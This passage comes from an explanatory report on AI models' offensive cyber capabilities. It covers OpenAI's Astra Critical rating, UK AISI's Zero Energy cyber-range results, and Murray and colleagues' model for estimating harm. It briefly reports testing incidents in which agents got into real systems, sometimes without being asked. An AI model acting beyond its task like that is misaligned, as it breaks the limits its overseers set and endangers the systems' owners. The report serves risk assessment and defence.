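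Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed in this category. In early August, the company announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities and was pausing some of the work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked stronger monitoring and security to both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. The company also paused some training runs (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). Reaching the threshold delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it, and OpenAI later released the model with additional safeguards.

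Constantin reports that UK AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results address only part of the definition of Critical. The models worked without guidance and got through a carefully protected network, but Zero Energy is only one network, and Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra in its tests of fully hardened products, described earlier. OpenAI rated the first Astra model in September and GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch in November. UK AISI published its results after both ratings, so they support decisions OpenAI had already made.

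In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski link the order to reports that a model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, which is a different skill from completing a multi-stage attack on a cyber range. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August.

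The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day they came out by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. This advice makes sense even if range scores overstate the danger, because closing off easy routes into a network also helps protect it against human attackers.

### From attack steps to estimates of harm

Murray and colleagues criticise thresholds for leaving out the thing that matters. A threshold registers that a model has a certain ability, but it doesn't measure the harm that would follow or how much a safeguard would reduce it. Their model, published in December 2025, tries to estimate the harm directly. For each of nine kinds of attack, it combines four factors:

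expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each of its ATT&CK steps. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a network, then a 50% chance of moving through it to the goal, and then a 50% chance of causing damage. The overall chance is 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year and each success causes $2 million in harm, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

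If the groups get an agent that never fails inside a network, as in the Zero Energy runs, the middle step's success rate rises from 50% to 100%. The overall chance of success rises to 10%, and the harm doubles to $40 million. A perfect range score can't raise the harm further, because the other steps still limit the attack. But if the agent is also cheap enough for each group to make 30 attempts instead of 10, the harm triples to $120 million, so in this example the cost of a run matters more than the success rate inside the network.

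Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attacks made without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one kind of attack, nine security experts answered in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. For the other kinds, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

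Each estimate had an uncertainty range. The team connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, and combined them using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for every factor from its range and calculates the harm. The spread of possible harms shows how uncertain the total is.

The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. The language models tended to estimate a smaller effect of AI on those quantities than the human experts did, so the total is least reliable where AI's low cost might matter most.

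Another limitation is that the benchmark scores come from Cybench, whose separate capture-the-flag challenges are a poor guide to performance in a whole network. Range results would be a better basis for estimating the steps inside a network, but they would not show how many people want to attack. Even with poor inputs, one advantage of the model is that critics can point to the particular number they dispute.

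### Imminent danger or weak networks?

People who see the range results as a sign of imminent danger can point to Zero Energy, a protected network with no planted path. Two models solved it the first time UK AISI tested them on it. According to Constantin, Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer. The testing incidents are also evidence that agents can get into real systems, sometimes without being asked.

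The opposing view is that the tests mostly measure how easy it is to get through undefended networks. The best evidence for it comes from Woodward and Rogoyski, who point out that the real campaigns observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They judge that AI lets attackers exploit such gaps on a larger scale but doesn't yet get them in where basic security is sound. UK AISI's own incident offers some support, since an alert maintainer was enough to stop the most serious attack.

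That assessment predates the Zero Energy results, which make it harder to defend. But they don't refute it, because of the misconfiguration described earlier and because nobody was responding to alerts. We would learn much more from a test against an active security team than from further runs on the same network.

The sceptics are probably right about most of the tests, but that is only partly reassuring. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves note that basic security failings account for most successful intrusions, so an agent that can attack only weakly defended networks would still have many targets. GTG-1002 also showed that a low success rate can be enough for an attacker with a list of organisations to try. The evidence that poorly protected organisations will be attacked more often is therefore much stronger than the evidence that well-defended ones will soon be breached.

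How soon this happens depends partly on who can use the strongest models. The public can use the Astra models only with safeguards on, but open-weight models don't have that protection. In July, UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same gap applied to the first Astra model, an open-weight equivalent could appear between January and April 2027, counting from the Astra model's Critical rating in September 2026. This extrapolation is rough because UK AISI measured the gap with older models and easier tests, and no open-weight model has a published result on Zero Energy.
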